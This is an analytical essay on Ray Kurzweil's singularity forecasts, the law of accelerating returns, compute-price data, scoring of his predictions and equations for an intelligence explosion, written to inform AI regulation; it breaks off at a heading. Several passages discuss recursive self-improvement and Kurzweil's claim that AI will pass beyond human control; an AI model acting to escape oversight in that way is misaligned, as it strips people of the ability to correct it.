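# Kurzweil's Singularity and the Case for Regulating Runaway Growth in Machine Intelligence

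## What does Kurzweil mean by the singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, driven by artificial intelligence (AI), changes faster than people can follow. The American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea. He expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to arrive in 2045. His forecast matters for regulation because change too fast for people to follow may also be too fast for legislatures, agencies and courts. How far the forecast supports any particular rule depends on exactly what he predicted, and he has not always described the singularity in the same way.

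Kurzweil made his name with machines that recognise patterns. He was the principal developer of the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind and the first CCD flatbed scanner. President Clinton gave him the National Medal of Technology, and he later joined Google as a researcher. His interest in forecasting grew out of his work as an inventor. In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that most inventors fail because the market and the supporting technologies are not ready when the invention is. He therefore began to chart how fast computers and other technologies were improving, so that he could design each product for the world that would exist when it came out.

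### The history of the word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no defined value, as when dividing by zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where density in theory becomes infinite. The mathematician John von Neumann applied it to history in the 1950s. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology speeding up towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. In Ulam's account, von Neumann did not give a date or mention thinking machines.

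The British mathematician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea in 1965, when he imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that outdoes any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) quotes the passage up to the claim that this machine is the last invention people need ever make, but leaves out the condition that ends Good's sentence, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

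Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the idea its present name in a 1983 magazine article, a 1986 novel and a paper for a 1993 symposium organised by NASA. He thought greater-than-human intelligence would probably arrive between 2005 and 2030. In *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), Jeremy Kahn, who edits *Fortune*'s AI coverage, quotes Vinge's description of the singularity as "the point where our models must be discarded and a new ...".

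Kurzweil had reached a similar view independently. At the end of his first book, written in the 1980s, he predicted that machines would match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050, and he found it hard to see past that event. In 1999 he settled on 2029 as the date for human-level machines. By 2001 he had adopted Vinge's term and expected the singularity just before the middle of the century.

### Kurzweil's definition and his dates

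In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) defined the singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it is "a rupture in the fabric of human history". In 2005, he described it as a future period in which the pace of change transforms human life irreversibly. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) shifts the emphasis again, to people merging with AI and adding to their minds millions of times the computing power that biology gave them: "This event is what I mean by the Singularity."

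Unlike the first two definitions, which describe a pace, the third describes something that happens to human brains. If nobody has a brain joined to a computer in 2045, the prediction will have failed under the third definition, however fast AI has advanced.

Kurzweil's date of 2029 is for a step before the singularity, when a machine passes the Turing test by conversing in text so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 without fixing the rules. Kurzweil has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules the two wrote themselves, which Kurzweil considers harder than most. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he gave the same year for artificial general intelligence, which he explained as a computer that can do anything a human can do. That is a larger claim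 than passing for human in a text conversation, so anyone who checks the forecast in 2029 will have to decide which claim to test.

He also told the interviewer how he had arrived at the year. He estimated that matching a human being would take about a trillion calculations per second, then used his price curve for computing to find when that level would be reached. His reasoning relies on what is now called compute, the computing power used to train, run or experiment on AI systems. Kurzweil tracks its price as the number of calculations per second that one dollar buys, adjusted for inflation.

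Kurzweil's account of what happens after 2029 is partly Good's argument. Kurzweil wrote that once machines can do engineering as people do, they will have access to their own designs and will improve them in an accelerating cycle that unaided human intelligence cannot follow. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems help design and train better AI systems, which contribute more in turn. Kurzweil's forecast depends on this cycle. Critics had objected that progress cannot keep accelerating because people would at some point be unable to keep up. He answered that by then people would no longer be doing most of the thinking.

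Kurzweil adds his own prediction that people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. The artificial part of a person's mind would soon have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. By 2045 the extension would be "many millions-fold", and he calls only that stage the singularity.

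He has held to both dates since. On Science Friday in June 2024, he kept 2045 and said that human-level AI would probably come sooner than 2029. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, an interview about the same book, he called 2029 a conservative view and described 2045 as the point "where we no longer have control of AI". He doesn't usually put it so darkly, but in 2001 he had already written that progress would "literally get out of our control" and that the belief that people have a hand on the plug was an illusion. His contribution to Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) is more optimistic, describing AI as one more way in which humans expand who they are, and gives no dates. Fortune identifies him there as an adviser to Subsense, a company that works on brain–computer interfaces, so he has a professional stake in the merger he predicts.

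Kurzweil's figures for the size of the change vary much more than his date for it. In 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's episode *Ray Kurzweil*, he said intelligence would multiply "many millions fold" by 2045, which agrees with his 2024 book. An article from the podcast network TWiT quotes him as expecting people to become "a million times smarter". But in January 2026, when the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him why the singularity should take another sixteen years after human-level AI, he answered that 2045 is when our intelligence will be a thousand times greater, according to an excerpt reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. Other writers attribute a billionfold increase to him, citing the 2005 book. As they usually quote it, that figure compares the machine intelligence created in 2045 with the intelligence of all humanity, so it isn't comparable with a multiple for one enhanced mind.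 Of the other figures, the "many millions-fold" printed in the 2024 book deserves the most weight, and the thousandfold may be no more than a loose remark in conversation. Kurzweil gives no unit for any of them. He switches between computing power, cognitive capacity and intelligence as if a millionfold increase in one were a millionfold increase in the others, which nobody has shown.

### Doubling, and why the growth stays finite

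Kurzweil's reasoning rests on exponential growth, which means growth by a constant factor in each unit of time. Something that grows exponentially has a fixed doubling time. If a quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it stands at

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

Kurzweil explained this with a story about the inventor of chess. When the emperor of China offers him a reward, the inventor asks for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. After n squares the total is 2ⁿ − 1 grains. At square 32, halfway through the board, the emperor owes about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field. At square 64 he owes about 18 million trillion, which would require rice fields covering twice the surface of the Earth. Kurzweil added that computers had doubled in performance slightly more than 32 times since the Second World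 War, so the world was just entering the second half of the board.

The same arithmetic gives a rough check on his multiples. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, and a millionfold increase takes about twenty. Kurzweil puts the current doubling time for computing per dollar at roughly sixteen months. At that rate, it would double twelve times between 2029 and 2045, increasing by a factor of about 4,000. So if machines match people in 2029, cheaper hardware alone would bring them near the thousandfold increase mentioned in the podcast. To reach many millions, he needs shorter doubling times, much more spending, better software or some combination of these. He does expect the doubling times to shrink, which would make the growth faster than exponential.

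One of Kurzweil's favourite images, the "knee of the curve" where an exponential trend turns explosive, is misleading. In 2005 he wrote that technology was beginning to reach the knee, and in 2024 he wrote that the world had entered the sharply steepening part in the early 2020s. But an exponential curve has no such place. It grows by the same percentage everywhere, and the apparent bend moves if you change the graph's scale. Kurzweil's own charts show this, since he plots computing power on a logarithmic axis, where steady doubling makes a straight line. A "knee" can sensibly mean only the moment when the quantity becomes large enough for people to notice. Institutions can react late because people don't notice the growth before then.

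Exponential growth also never reaches infinity. Kurzweil illustrates the mathematical singularity with the function y = 1/x, which rises past every limit as x shrinks towards zero. The chessboard formula, by contrast, gives a finite number for any date, however distant. Kurzweil already acknowledged this in the 2001 essay, where he described the singularity as a nearly vertical stretch of growth but wrote that mathematically there is no discontinuity and "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". In the 2024 book he calls the word a metaphor for our inability to comprehend the change at our present level of intelligence. Critics who object that nothing real can become infinite are therefore disputing a claim he does not make.

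### Three senses of one word

Kurzweil's singularity is a very steep but finite acceleration of technological change, which people survive by enhancing themselves and becoming part of it. Vinge defines the singularity as the point past which the models people use to predict the future stop working, so sensible forecasters make no claims about what follows. Kurzweil agrees that unenhanced humans will be unable to keep up, but he thinks we can still say meaningful things about life afterwards, and he describes it over several hundred pages. Good defines his intelligence explosion by its cause, machines that design better machines, so it would still be an explosion if someone could predict its course exactly.

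The senses overlap, since Vinge also wrote of a runaway and Kurzweil relies on machines that redesign themselves. They also conflict, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007. Kurzweil extends today's trends smoothly past the arrival of self-improving AI. Progress should rise above the trend at that point if Good is right, and if Vinge is right, nobody should extend the trend that far.

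By 2026 the difference mattered in practice, because prominent people in the industry had begun to announce that the singularity was here. Kahn reports that Elon Musk made the claim in January, that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman agreed in July, and that Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke more carefully of "the foothills". Clark was using a version of Vinge's sense, in which AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep pace. These statements do not bring Kurzweil's date forward. In January 2026 he still gave it as 2045 and still described the singularity in terms of brains.

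### Fast, self-accelerating, unbounded

Any argument for regulation based on the singularity relies on at least one of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

Progress may simply be fast. The payments company Stripe told Kahn that from January 2026 new sign-ups were 50% higher than a year earlier, and that the number of companies incorporating through its service more than doubled. These figures are signs of fast progress, but they don't show whether AI is making AI better.

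Progress is self-accelerating when its results make further progress faster, as would happen if each AI system shortened the work of building the next. Acceleration alone doesn't show this, because a laboratory that doubles its staff and chips every year may also speed up, though it will slow down when the money runs out. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" includes both mechanisms. Better tools help build the next tools, and success attracts more resources.

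Growth is unbounded when it has no ceiling. Unbounded growth need not accelerate, since a quantity that rises by one unit a year will eventually pass any limit. Kurzweil is not quite consistent about whether the growth of machine intelligence is unbounded. He writes that machines will augment their capacities "without limit", but a few pages later he writes that the acceleration will continue until intelligence has nearly saturated the matter and energy nearby, after which it spreads outward into space.

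A government could base regulation on the claim that AI growth is fast, that it accelerates itself, or that it has no ceiling. Speed alone would be a reason for quicker reporting and shorter review periods. Self-acceleration adds a reason to act early, because AI advances further during a later delay than during an earlier one of the same length. The absence of a ceiling would suggest that no safeguard built for today's systems will remain adequate forever. This last claim is by far the hardest to establish, but regulators may not need it, because growth in AI capability that feeds on itself and may outpace institutions is runaway growth in the sense that matters to them, whether or not it has a limit.

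Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with the story of a lake owner who watches for lily pads, which double every few days. For months he sees only small patches, and with less than 1 percent of the water covered, he takes his family on holiday. While he is away, the pads double seven times, a 128-fold increase that is enough to cover the lake. The fish are dead by the time the pads reach the shore and stop spreading.

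## What is the law of accelerating returns, and how well has it predicted?

Kurzweil's predicted dates depend on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. According to this law, evolutionary processes, including technology, use their own products to speed up their progress, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. His best evidence for it is a chart of the cost of computing.

### How the law works

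In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil says that each stage of evolution uses the methods produced by the previous stage to create the next. After DNA gave living things a record of what had worked, evolution ran faster, and engineers now use computers to design better computers. He argues that this feedback is enough to make progress exponential.

As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, which makes its growth rate rise. Kurzweil supports this step with a short set of growth equations. He calls the result double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. This is faster than exponential growth but still finite at every date.

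Kurzweil calls a particular method a paradigm, and his usual example is the shrinking of transistors on a flat chip. Every paradigm eventually reaches its limits. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) expects a successor each time because research money moves to possible replacements as a paradigm matures, and one of these is usually already in use in some niche. For example, engineers in the 1950s shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer keep a vacuum inside them, and by about 1960 transistors had a strong market in portable radios.

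Kurzweil has changed the law's scope over time. The 2001 essay applies it to all technology and, more broadly, to any evolutionary process. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) restricted it to information technologies, in response to people who had noticed razors going from one blade to two to four and asked where the eight-blade razor was. In the TED talk *The Last 6 Decades of AI*, Kurzweil (2024) again applied it to "every single technology". The narrow version is easier to test because computing has an obvious measure of progress.

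Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. They span five paradigms: the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census, the relay machines of wartime codebreaking, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The points curved upwards on his logarithmic scale, where steady doubling would have produced a straight line. Computing per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by the time he wrote.

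He fitted a formula to the points. If C is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

The formula gives a doubling time that keeps shrinking, from about four years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950, 1.2 years in 2000 and less than eleven months by 2025. This is a prediction that later prices could contradict.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

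The best-known number in the essay is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. Kurzweil gets there from an estimate that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. He doesn't show the sum, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose each decade runs from start to finish at the rate it reaches at its end. The first then counts as 2 × 10 years, the next as 4 × 10, and the last as 1,024 × 10:

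10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

The same convention also reproduces Kurzweil's claim that the next 25 years would bring a century of progress. The first decade counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40, and half of the third as another 40, which adds up to 100. Applied backwards, the convention makes the whole twentieth century equal to 20 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. That is the figure in Kurzweil's 2004 restatement, but the 2001 essay has 25.

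A rate that doubles smoothly, however, does not jump to its closing value on the first day of the decade. With continuous growth the total is

∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years,

and if each decade counted at its opening rate, the answer would be 10,230. So on his own assumption the headline figure is nearly 40 percent too high.

A bigger problem is how to define a year of progress. Either total would be a measurement only if people could count units of progress without knowing the answer in advance. Kurzweil's rate is a rate of paradigm shifts, so someone would need to define a paradigm shift, list them, and decide whether the steam engine and the World Wide Web count equally. Kurzweil's calculation includes no such list.

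Computing per dollar does have data behind it, but the data don't settle how many years of progress a century contains. Suppose computing per dollar doubles every eighteen months for a hundred years. The century then contains 100 years of progress at the starting rate if progress is measured in doublings, since every year brings the same number of them, but more than 10²⁰ years if it is measured in calculations per second gained. Both measures correctly describe the same curve. Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years falls between them because he assumed a ten-year doubling. It illustrates what a ten-year doubling would imply if there were a quantity that doubled, so I would not call it an error.

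By Kurzweil's arithmetic, the quarter-century since 2001 should have brought four or five times as much technical change as the whole twentieth century. Nobody has a way to measure technical change that would test this, but on an ordinary reading it is hard to believe, given that the twentieth century produced the aeroplane, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer.

According to the 2005 book, the twentieth century amounted to 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and the world would repeat that progress in 14 years, then again in seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that such a series soon becomes absurd. It does if each period is half as long as the last, because infinitely many periods would then fit in before 2028. A rate that doubles every decade avoids this problem, because it gives periods of about 12.5, 6.6 and 4.5 years, which go on shrinking more and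 more slowly.

### The curve after 2001

Kurzweil's own later figures are the simplest check on his formula. In the TED talk he put computing in 1939 at 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar and a new Nvidia chip at half a trillion. He gave the gain as 75 quadrillion times, which is about 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every year and a half. He has been careless with the endpoint. In *AI escape velocity*, an interview with the venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners, he ended the chart with a Google computer at 130 billion and gave the gain as 20 quadrillion. On Science Friday he gave the 75 quadrillion figure for nearly the same machine. The error hardly affects the doubling time, since a factor of four is only two doublings out of 56.

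The change in the shape of the curve matters more. Kurzweil told Science Friday that his data make "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means plain exponential growth. In 2001 he had described the line as surprisingly not straight, and in 2010 he still called the growth doubly exponential. The charts' starting dates probably explain part of the change. The older chart includes the slowly improving calculators of the early twentieth century, which account for much of the bend, while the newer one starts in 1939.

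His recent numbers also fall well below the old curve. For 2024, the formula gives about 23 trillion calculations per second per dollar, but he reported half a trillion, roughly a fiftieth of that.

Independent data series show a similar pattern. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), which the research group AI Impacts later extended to 2017, compares four long-run datasets. In one, the economist William Nordhaus found that computing per dollar had grown by 55 percent a year since 1940, but by less than 30 percent in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80 percent after 1980. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, using different data, also found that growth slowed in the 1970s and 1980s and then recovered. Growth was slow again between 2011 and 2017. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, covers the most recent years with a series that divides the computing performance of all the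 AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. The table converts these growth rates into doubling times.

| Series | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 1910–1950 | 3 years |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 1950–1966 | 2 years |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | around 2000 | 1 year |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | 1939–2024 | 1.5 years |
| Nordhaus, in AI Impacts | 1960s and 1970s | more than 2.6 years |
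| Nordhaus, in AI Impacts | 1980–2001 | 1.2 years |
| AI Impacts | 2011–2017 | 3 to 4.8 years |
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

These series use different machines and different units, so small differences between them mean little. But they show no steady shortening of the doubling time. Growth alternately sped up and slowed down, and the year-long doublings that Kurzweil saw around 2000 look like the peak of one of the fast periods. Even within the three years it studied, Epoch AI found almost no improvement until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling per year, as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Its 90 percent confidence interval for the doubling time, 1.4 to 2.3 years, includes the value from Kurzweil's straight line but not the one from his formula.

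The essay also forecasts that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain by about 2023. Kurzweil estimated that capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron, and 200 calculations per second per connection. He specified the simple calculations that neural networks use, so AI chips doing 8-bit arithmetic are a fair comparison. Based on Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 spent on the average AI chip at the end of 2025 bought about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ such operations per second, less than a hundredth of the target. Adjusting the $1,000 for inflation since 2001 narrows the gap to about sixtyfold. At the current pace, the price would reach his target in the second half of the 2030s.

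The formula still has defenders. A 2023 online essay, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, argues that measured doubling times of two to three years reflect only one paradigm as it flattens, and that the century-long curve implies a doubling time of 0.93 years. In a reply, a former chip designer counted six years for the hundredfold improvement that began in 1997, then nine and eleven years for the next two, which means doubling times were lengthening. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, average performance per dollar in Epoch AI's series rose 2.5-fold, whereas a doubling time of 0.93 years would have produced almost an eightfold rise.

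Kurzweil's point about resources holds up better. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Higher spending therefore accounts for most of the growth, and cheaper chips account for the rest. Success has attracted money, as the law predicts, but the money has not produced the ever-shorter doubling times that Kurzweil expected. His favourite observation about the curve, that wars and the Great Depression left no mark on it, is hard to reconcile with the idea that spending sets its pace. The curve also doesn't show how much research effort each doubling took.

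### Milestones chosen with hindsight

Kurzweil draws evidence from the history of life as well as from computers. His chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots milestones from the first cells to the personal computer by how long ago each happened and how long passed before the next. On logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line, and the time between milestones shrinks towards the present.

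But people who list great events remember the recent past in more detail. Suppose a list has about as many entries for the last 100 years as for the previous 900, and as many again for the 9,000 before that. The gaps between entries will then shrink in proportion to their distance from the present, and the line will be straight however fast the world was changing. A scholar who drew the chart in 1500 could have found history speeding up towards 1500.

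Kurzweil replies that lists by many different people show the same pattern. One compilation he reproduces is by Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster. Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* recounts that Modis combined thirteen sources, including himself, into a set of "canonical milestones". Using many compilers removes the quirks of any one of them, but they still share a bias because they all look back from about the same date.

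Modis, who by his own account once believed he was the first to discover the acceleration, drew the opposite conclusion from his milestones. He fitted them with an S-shaped curve whose fastest point fell around 1990, and in 2002 he predicted that change would begin to slow. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis looked back after twenty years and reported that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His own curve puts the next milestone around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

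This is a better test than the chart, because the dates came from a rule. Someone still has to judge what counts as a milestone, though, and a person impressed by smartphones or deep learning could propose them for the missing years. The physicist Jonathan Huebner, whose work Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* mentions with little sympathy, concluded that the rate of innovation had peaked in 1873 or in 1916, depending on the measure. Because the choice of measure can move the peak by four decades, the milestones are about equally weak as evidence for or against acceleration.

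### S-curves

Rabbits in a new country multiply exponentially until they run short of food, and then their numbers level off. The standard model of such growth is the logistic curve, or S-curve. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) argues that every real-world exponential is the early part of an S-curve.

Early data cannot show whether growth is exponential or follows an S-curve. If the two curves start out together, the S-curve lies below the exponential by exactly the fraction of its ceiling that it has reached, so at 13 percent of the ceiling it is 13 percent lower. Kurzweil's chart covers nearly seventeen powers of ten, and on that scale a 13 percent difference is smaller than the dots, so an exponential would appear to fit the past perfectly in either case.

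Kurzweil grants most of this. He describes every paradigm as an S-curve and claims only that successive paradigms together produce continuing exponential growth. He also accepts that physics ultimately limits this growth. In 2001 he did not expect it to approach that limit this century, but in 2010 he expected it to reach the limit late in the century. Scott Aaronson, a sceptic, notes in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil is not naive enough to extend his curves forever. So the dispute is over whether the next paradigm will arrive on time.

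Here his record is mixed. In 2001 he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. Chips did change, but Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* attributes the gains mainly to growing transistor counts and better semiconductor manufacturing, along with designs specialised for AI. These gains still belong to the fifth paradigm. One could call AI chips a sixth, and the essay defending the formula comes close to doing so when it uses the term "GPU paradigm". But if any successful redesign can be counted as a new paradigm after the fact, the claim that a new paradigm will arrive can't be wrong, and so it no longer predicts anything.

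### From cheap computing to intelligence

Forecasting machine intelligence from the price of computation requires an estimate of how many calculations per second intelligence takes. In 2001, Kurzweil's estimate was 2 × 10¹⁶. In the TED talk, he bases the 2029 date on a trillion, which is 20,000 times less. The smaller figure doesn't lead to 2029 by itself, because at 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, a trillion per second cost less than eight dollars in 2023. It fits the date only if he means a trillion per second for one dollar, and his argument includes no reason why a machine as capable as a person should cost a dollar.

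Kurzweil has argued that such errors barely matter, because under exponential growth even a large one shifts the date by only a few years. The size of the shift depends on the doubling time. At Epoch AI's 1.7 years, an error of a factor of ten shifts the date by more than five and a half years, and a factor of 20,000 shifts it by about 24 years.

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil calls hardware necessary but not sufficient for machine intelligence. He says the software would most likely come from reverse engineering the brain, eventually with the help of tiny robots scanning it from inside the capillaries. AI did not develop that way. But he also describes training massively parallel neural networks to read, then having them read all the world's literature. That is a fair description of a large language model, written two decades early, and it counts for more than his mistake about brain scanning.

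By 2024 he had changed his view of the bottleneck again, telling Bessemer Venture Partners that "we have the calculations" and that the missing ingredient was data. If so, the date no longer depends on computing getting cheaper.

Recent prices also suggest that hardware accounts for the smaller share of progress in AI. Thompson (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Chips that improve by 49 percent a year explain between a sixth and a quarter of that, measured in doublings, so better algorithms and competition between suppliers must explain the rest. This supports Kurzweil's broad claim that information technology gets cheaper at a remarkable rate, but his hardware chart misses most of this decline. Thompson also urges caution in judging progress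 by test scores, because much of the improvement in the highest scores has come from models that cost more to run.

### How his forecasts have scored

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published in 1999, made predictions for 2009, which Kurzweil graded himself in 2010. Of 147 predictions, he marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and three as wrong. The first two groups make up the 86 percent that his admirers often quote.

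Kurzweil's explanations show how he reached his score. He had predicted that people would commonly wear computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted iPods clipped to blouses as meeting this. He counted music players and cameras towards his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard. He marked predictions as essentially correct if he expected them to come true within a few years, because he had forecast by the decade. He sets out his reasoning for anyone to check, so this isn't dishonest, but he gives himself the benefit of nearly every doubt. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* calls scoring him "a difficult and contentious exercise", and reports an earlier self-assessment of the same book in which he counted 108 predictions and found 102 of them correct or essentially correct.

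For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, had nine volunteers judge 172 statements from the book on a five-point scale from true to false. They made 531 assessments in all. Armstrong told them to allow Kurzweil two extra years, to 2011, and not to penalise obvious predictions. He also told them not to resolve ambiguity in Kurzweil's favour, and to ask whether someone who had believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. The volunteers rated 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A separate group on a volunteering site gave harsher ratings, of 30 and 57 percent.

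These graders were volunteers from online forums, and some may have been unaware of products that already existed. Armstrong also counted "Intelligent roads are in use" and "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional" as separate statements, so one failed idea could earn a point for its own qualification. Even so, the gap between 86 percent and 42 percent is too large to attribute to how the predictions were counted. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. Nobody has worked out what score a well-informed guesser would have got, so it is hard to conclude more than that.

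The predictions for 2019 did worse. Armstrong split them into 105 statements for *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020), and 34 volunteers returned 3,078 assessments. They rated about a quarter true or weakly true, and half plainly false. All the volunteers agreed on only five statements, which they called false and which mostly concerned virtual reality and three-dimensional images in phone calls. Some of the failed predictions were merely early. Others have been slow to come true for reasons that have little to do with computing. For example, people could have held most of their meetings online years before the pandemic forced them to.

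Other graders have been even harsher. The New Atlantis reports that Alex Knapp of *Forbes* found most of the predictions for 2009 wrong, including one of continued economic expansion, which came due during a severe recession. The programmer Dan Luu graded a list of predictions on Wikipedia and found 7 percent accurate. That figure isn't comparable with Armstrong's, because Luu used a different list and read the predictions strictly. Luu argues that Kurzweil rounds evidence up until it fits an accelerating curve.

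Life expectancy is his clearest example. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and would gain more than a year per year within a decade. Luu puts the actual rate in the United States at about 0.2 years per year. In 2024 Kurzweil told Science Friday that the threshold would come between 2029 and 2035, at least 18 years later than he first predicted.

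When Kurzweil has been wrong, he has usually expected too much change too soon, particularly in hardware, medicine and daily life. His forecasts about software have been more accurate. Anyone who wants to use the law of accelerating returns to justify regulation therefore has reason to trust it more on AI than on the rest of the singularity, and to be careful with any date that depends on the growth rate itself rising.

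### The forecast for 2029

Kurzweil's most important forecast is human-level AI by 2029, and in late 2026 it is holding up well. He says that at a Stanford conference soon after he made it, most of the experts expected human-level AI to take a century. This report has no other source for the story, and his tellings put the audience at anywhere from hundreds of people to about a thousand. But few would dispute that he was far ahead of most of the field. By 2024 he was defending the date against people who thought it too late, and in 2026 several industry leaders were saying that the singularity itself had begun.

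Whether Kurzweil's Turing test forecast proves right will depend partly on how passing is judged. He told Bessemer Venture Partners that machines would count as having passed only once most people agreed that they had. He expected that agreement to begin forming in 2025. General agreement is harder to judge than the outcome of his bet with Kapor, which has written rules.

If everyone agrees in 2029 that Kurzweil's forecast for that year was right, that would be a remarkable success and a reason to take his next forecast more seriously than most. But it would not be evidence that progress accelerates afterwards. Until machines can do the work of AI researchers, the progress he extrapolated comes mainly from people with growing budgets and better tools. His forecast for 2045 depends on what happens when machines take over that work, and his record before then is little evidence about it.

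Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the best recent measure of capability, is also ambiguous. Its leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning training. The rate of improvement seems to have jumped once and then held steady, but the index's scale is arbitrary, so steady growth on it could still coincide with acceleration in something that matters more.

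Kurzweil's date doesn't depend on acceleration. On his own straight line, with a doubling every year and a half, a dollar buys a trillion calculations per second sometime between 2025 and 2028. A forecaster in 1999 who expected a constant doubling time could have drawn the same line and named the same year.

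## Could machine intelligence grow without bound?

If AI systems take over AI research, as Kurzweil expects, AI capability may grow at a rising rate. Some equations for such growth reach infinity on a definite date, while others accelerate forever but stay finite at every date. The difference matters less for regulation than one might expect, because a curve that stays finite can be far higher than one that reaches infinity, until shortly before that date.

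### The equations

Most models of an intelligence explosion start from one equation. Let A be capability on some numerical scale, and dA/dt the speed at which it increases. Then

dA/dt = kA^r,

where k is a constant and r sets how strongly present capability speeds up further gains. If r = 0, capability has no effect on its own growth and rises by the same amount each year. Between 0 and 1 it speeds up, but more slowly than any exponential. At r = 1, twice the capability means twice the speed, which is exponential growth. Above 1, twice the capability means more than twice the speed, so each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. Those shrinking times add up to a finite total, and A reaches infinity when they run out. This is singular growth. If A starts at 1, the date is

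t* = 1/(k(r − 1)).

An exponent only slightly above 1 puts the date far off but never removes it.

This equation makes it look as though anything faster than exponential must end in infinity. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the impression comes from the choice of a power of A. For a general rule dA/dt = f(A), the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

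t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞.

Growth is singular if this integral is finite. For f(A) = kA log A the integral is infinite, although A log A rises faster than A. The solution is

A(t) = A₀^(e^(kt)),

which is double-exponential growth, so A stays finite at every date.

The table shows several of these curves. Each starts at 1 and would double in a year if its initial growth rate stayed constant. The logarithmic row uses A + A log A, because log 1 is zero and growth would otherwise never begin.

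| Speed of growth proportional to | After 5 years | After 10 years | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a constant (r = 0) | 4.5 | 8 | never |
| √A (r = 0.5) | 7.5 | 20 | never |
| A (r = 1) | 32 | 1,024 | never |
| A + A log A | 3 × 10¹³ | about 10⁴⁴⁴ | never |
| A^1.1 | 70 | 135,000 | after 14.4 years |
| A² | – | – | after 1.4 years |

After eight years, the double-exponential curve has passed 10¹¹⁰. The curve for A^1.1 has grown only about 3,200-fold, although it is due to reach infinity in its fifteenth year. No physical quantity could follow the double-exponential curve for long. But someone who asked only which curve was "unbounded in finite time" would worry about the A^1.1 curve, which grew far more slowly over those eight years.

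### Kurzweil's equations

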